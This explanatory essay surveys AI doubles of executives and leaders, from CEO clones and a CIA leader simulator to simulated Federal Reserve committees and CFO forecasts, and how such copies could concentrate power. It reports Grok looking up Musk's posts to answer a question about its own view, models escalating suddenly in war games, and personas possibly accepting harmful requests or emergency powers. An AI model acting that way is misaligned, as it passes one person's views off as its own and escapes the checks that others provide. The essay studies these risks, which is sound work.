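Some executives have used AI doubles to address investors. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the payments company Klarna, used an AI version of himself to announce its third-quarter results in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2026, Sam Sidhu of Customers Bank told analysts that his AI clone had delivered his prepared remarks, according to Entrepreneur's *Have a Complaint?*. Sidhu's clone had no more authority than a recording.

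People don't always give someone's double the same standing as the original. Lou Shipley, a lecturer at Harvard Business School, told The Straits Times that offering his double for student meetings "didn't go very well", because the students wanted to meet him.

The CIA imitates foreign leaders to predict what they will do. The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times report from January of that year, describes a tool, developed by the agency over two years, that lets analysts question virtual presidents and prime ministers. These virtual leaders have no authority, but their mistakes could still matter. If a virtual president were more aggressive than the real one, analysts might warn of an attack that nobody was planning. The error could be hard to notice, because an inaccurate imitation can still seem authentic.

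### Grok and Elon Musk

A chatbot can also spread a powerful person's opinions without playing that person. In July 2025, two days after Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, Willison (2025, *Grok*) asked the chatbot for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok wrote in its reasoning that it had no personal opinions. It then searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, writing that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel". In another user's trial, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

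Grok's system prompt told it to consult sources representing all sides of a controversy and didn't mention Musk. Willison guessed that Grok looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. The wording of the question seemed to matter. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for each side. Grok didn't search for Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

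By 13 July, xAI had added a comment to the system prompt saying that this behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the model itself was in progress. On 15 July, xAI gave an explanation close to Willison's: when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, then searched for statements by xAI or Musk "to align itself with the company". xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

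Grok was deferring to Musk, not imitating him. A model that defers to him looks up his opinions and adopts only those he has stated. If he changes his mind in public, its answers can change the same day. A model that imitates him infers what he would say, even about subjects he has never discussed, and it may pick up his appetite for risk along with his opinions. A researcher could tell the two apart by asking about a subject on which Musk had said nothing. A deferring model would find no opinion to adopt, while an imitating model would still infer one.

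Either way, one person's opinions could reach everyone who uses the chatbot. Grok deferred while speaking as itself, so preventing a model from adopting personas wouldn't prevent deference. Users noticed the deference because Grok displayed its searches. If Grok had absorbed the same opinions in training, they would have looked like its own.

### Simulated office-holders

Central bankers are good subjects for simulation because they vote on a number and explain their views at length in public. The Federal Open Market Committee sets the main US interest rate. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) had GPT-4o play each of the committee's 12 voting members, using their biographies, recent speeches and apparent policy leanings. The persona for Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's new chair, described his speaking style, his view that "inflation is a choice" and his belief that productivity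 gains from AI justified lower rates. In each meeting, the simulated members discussed the economy and then the rate they favoured, after which the chair proposed a rate and the committee voted.

Kazinnik and Sinclair tested the simulation on 218 meetings between 2000 and June 2026. It missed the actual rate by an average of 8.3 basis points, or 0.083 percentage points. It correctly predicted whether the committee would raise, lower or hold the rate in 91% of the meetings. The committee left the rate unchanged at 144 of the 218 meetings, which is an easy outcome to guess. At the other 74, the average error was 12.8 basis points.

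The model could often recall past decisions when asked directly. But its average error was almost the same for meetings after its training data ended (9.1 basis points) as for earlier ones (8.2), so memory probably doesn't explain the results.

These figures measure how well the simulation predicts the committee as a whole, so errors in simulating individual members could cancel out. The same is true of *MiniFed* (2024), which gave its agents the personalities and demographic profiles of selected members, and of *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025). *FedSight AI* reports better results than *MiniFed*, with 93.75% accuracy for 2023 and 2024. The committee holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so this is probably 15 correct predictions out of 16.

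In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the finance chiefs of public companies and rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They compared its ratings with 6,075 answers that the real finance chiefs gave between 2002 and 2025. Those individual answers were never public, so the model couldn't have learned them in training. For 3,594 of the answers, the researchers varied the prompt's contents.

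| Information given to the model | Variation in real answers explained |
|---|---|
| Web search | 9.5% |
| Profile of the executive and company | 9.5% |
| Profile and web search | 9.6% |
| The executive's past answers | 30.8% |
| Past answers and profile | 35.7% |
| Past answers, profile and web search | 37.5% |

The profile included the executive's name, so a name, a job and a web search revealed little about how optimistic that person was. Past answers helped far more. Among executives with more than three past answers, the model explained 49% of the variation. Graham and colleagues also checked whether the model was just repeating the executive's previous answer, and found that it predicted the new answer better than the previous answer alone did.

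Without past answers, the doubles of different executives were very similar. In a typical quarter, their ratings varied 26% as much as the real executives' did, compared with 90% when past answers were available. A company that built doubles of several executives from public profiles might get nearly the same advice from each one.

### The missing experiment on ambition

Predicting someone's optimism or vote on interest rates doesn't show what they would do to gain power. No published experiment seems to have given models the identities of several heads of state or chief executives and measured how much risk the models took or how much power they sought. The experiments with Hitler's and Stalin's identities measured harmful answers, not whether the models would seize control if they could.

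The closest study, *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues, 2026), concerns moral choices. The researchers collected interviews, news articles and annual reports for chief executives of drug and biotechnology companies. A text-analysis program scored each executive on five moral concerns, such as avoiding harm and loyalty to one's group. The researchers then built several virtual versions of 25 of the executives and gave each version a moral questionnaire.

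Personas given the scores and basic biographical details answered in line with the scores on four of the five concerns, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.67. For respect for authority, the correlation was 0.18. The answers of personas given only the executives' own words showed little relation to the scores. The words may still have been the better guide to the real executives, because nobody knows how accurate the program's scores were.

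Garzon-Vico and colleagues then gave 181 virtual executives dilemmas about killing one person to save several. In an earlier study of 307 ordinary people, those who cared more about avoiding harm were less willing to accept the killing. This link was weaker among the virtual executives. The researchers suggest that the model may fail to capture the emotional weight of such choices, or that real executives may reason more coldly than other people do. They had no answers from the real executives, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

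*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour (2025)* found that GPT-4o was neutral about risk by default, but became risk-seeking or risk-averse when prompted with certain personality traits. A famous leader's name might suggest such traits, though the study didn't test names. The job title of chief executive doesn't necessarily make a model bold by itself. *Can LLMs Be CEOs? (2026)*, which tests models in a generic version of that role, gives a "conservative default" as an example of a bias that models may bring to the role.

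In war games, models usually play countries instead of leaders. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises two earlier studies of this kind. In one, all five models tended to escalate suddenly, and the worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback. In the other, models were most aggressive when playing the United States or the United Kingdom.

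Elbaum and Panter repeated the first war game with a small model, Mistral-7B. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting reduced its average escalation score by 57%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01, which made its choices less random, reduced the score by 48%. *AI Arms and Influence (2026)* found that simulated nuclear crises with the same starting conditions had very different outcomes depending on which models were playing.

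An experiment on leaders would have to separate the effect of a name from these other influences. Researchers could give one model the same crisis under the names of two presidents of the same country with very different records on war, and under the name of an invented president. They could then offer each persona emergency powers with no end date and record whether it accepts them and, if so, whether it gives them up after the crisis.

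### How copies could concentrate power

Rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, and his deputy refused too. The next official in line carried out the order, but the public outcry badly damaged Nixon. Copies of Nixon in those jobs would probably all have obeyed.

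Obedient AI agents with no particular character would also have carried out the order. But a copy of a leader could do what the leader wanted without being told, leaving no order for anyone to expose. A model might also refuse a harmful request as an ordinary assistant but accept it while playing a ruler.

The simulated Federal Reserve committee suggests how much independent colleagues can matter. In one experiment by Kazinnik and Sinclair, a president privately demanded a particular interest rate from the chair, but the other members outvoted the chair and the decision didn't change. When the president made the demand publicly, the members' own preferred rates moved by about a tenth of what the president wanted, and no voting rule could correct for that. Removing discussion increased dissent by about 40%, and Kazinnik and Sinclair think members can resist a politically controlled chair because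 they build consensus. An earlier version, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2025), found that political pressure increased dissent.

Changing the members had a larger effect than changing the chair. In a scenario with high inflation and a weak economy, replacing four of the 12 members with past members known for favouring high rates changed the year-end rate by 1.68 percentage points. These results come from models playing officials, so real officials might resist more or less. But a committee of copies of the chair would have nobody to outvote the chair.

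Copies also make the same mistakes. Suppose each member of a committee of n people misjudges the best interest rate, with a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If 12 members each have a typical error of 0.5 percentage points and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), their average has a typical error of 0.14 points. If all 12 are copies of one person, ρ is close to 1 and the average is hardly more accurate than a single member. Doubles of 12 different people might not help much either if they are as similar as the finance chiefs' doubles were without past answers.

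A double can make it unclear who is responsible for a decision. Sidhu is clearly responsible for the remarks he prepared for his clone. But suppose an employee asks a chief executive's double whether to postpone a safety test, the double agrees, and someone is hurt. The employee can say the chief executive approved the delay, but the chief executive can deny being consulted. Some leaders might welcome this, because it would let them get things done without giving the orders themselves.

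Doubles could also shield leaders from criticism. Klarna's marketing chief, David Sandström, made an avatar for employees to complain to, explaining that he "just didn't want to hear the whining". The company's customer phone line, which uses a clone of Siemiatkowski's voice, does pass complaints to staff who can act on them, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski Clones Voice for Customer Service Hotline*.

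Finally, a double can outlast the person. Leaders retire, lose elections and die, and their successors often change course. A start-up called Sensay plans to create AI versions of departing employees that stay on as a kind of consultant. This could be useful when an engineer leaves. But if a founder's double kept a vote on the board, or a ruler's double kept command of the police, it could preserve that person's values long after successors would have replaced those values with their own. The real person might also have changed their mind by then.

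### What could keep a double in check?

While the person imitated is alive and in office, someone can be held responsible for the double. Allaire can read what his skill tells employees, correct it or switch it off, and Circle's board can hold him to account. But checking a double's conversations takes time, and Lennybot, a double of the podcast host Lenny Rachitsky, has about 100 a day. Oversight by the person imitated also doesn't help if that person is the one abusing power.

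A known character may be easier to predict than an unfamiliar AI, though being able to predict a tyrant's double wouldn't make it safe. Voters and colleagues have often watched a leader for years, and in the simulated Federal Reserve committee, a model used such a record to predict many decisions. But the simulation's largest errors came at emergency meetings, even though the model, when asked directly, could recall what the committee had decided. A leader's double would also be most dangerous in emergencies, when there may be little time to correct it.

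An organisation can also limit a double to giving advice. This could help subordinates stand up to a boss, as when Uber's staff use the Dara AI to prepare for objections. But employees may treat advice from their boss's double as an instruction. A company could check this by counting how many proposals still reached the executive after the double criticised them. If almost none did, the double would be making decisions, although its formal role was to advise.
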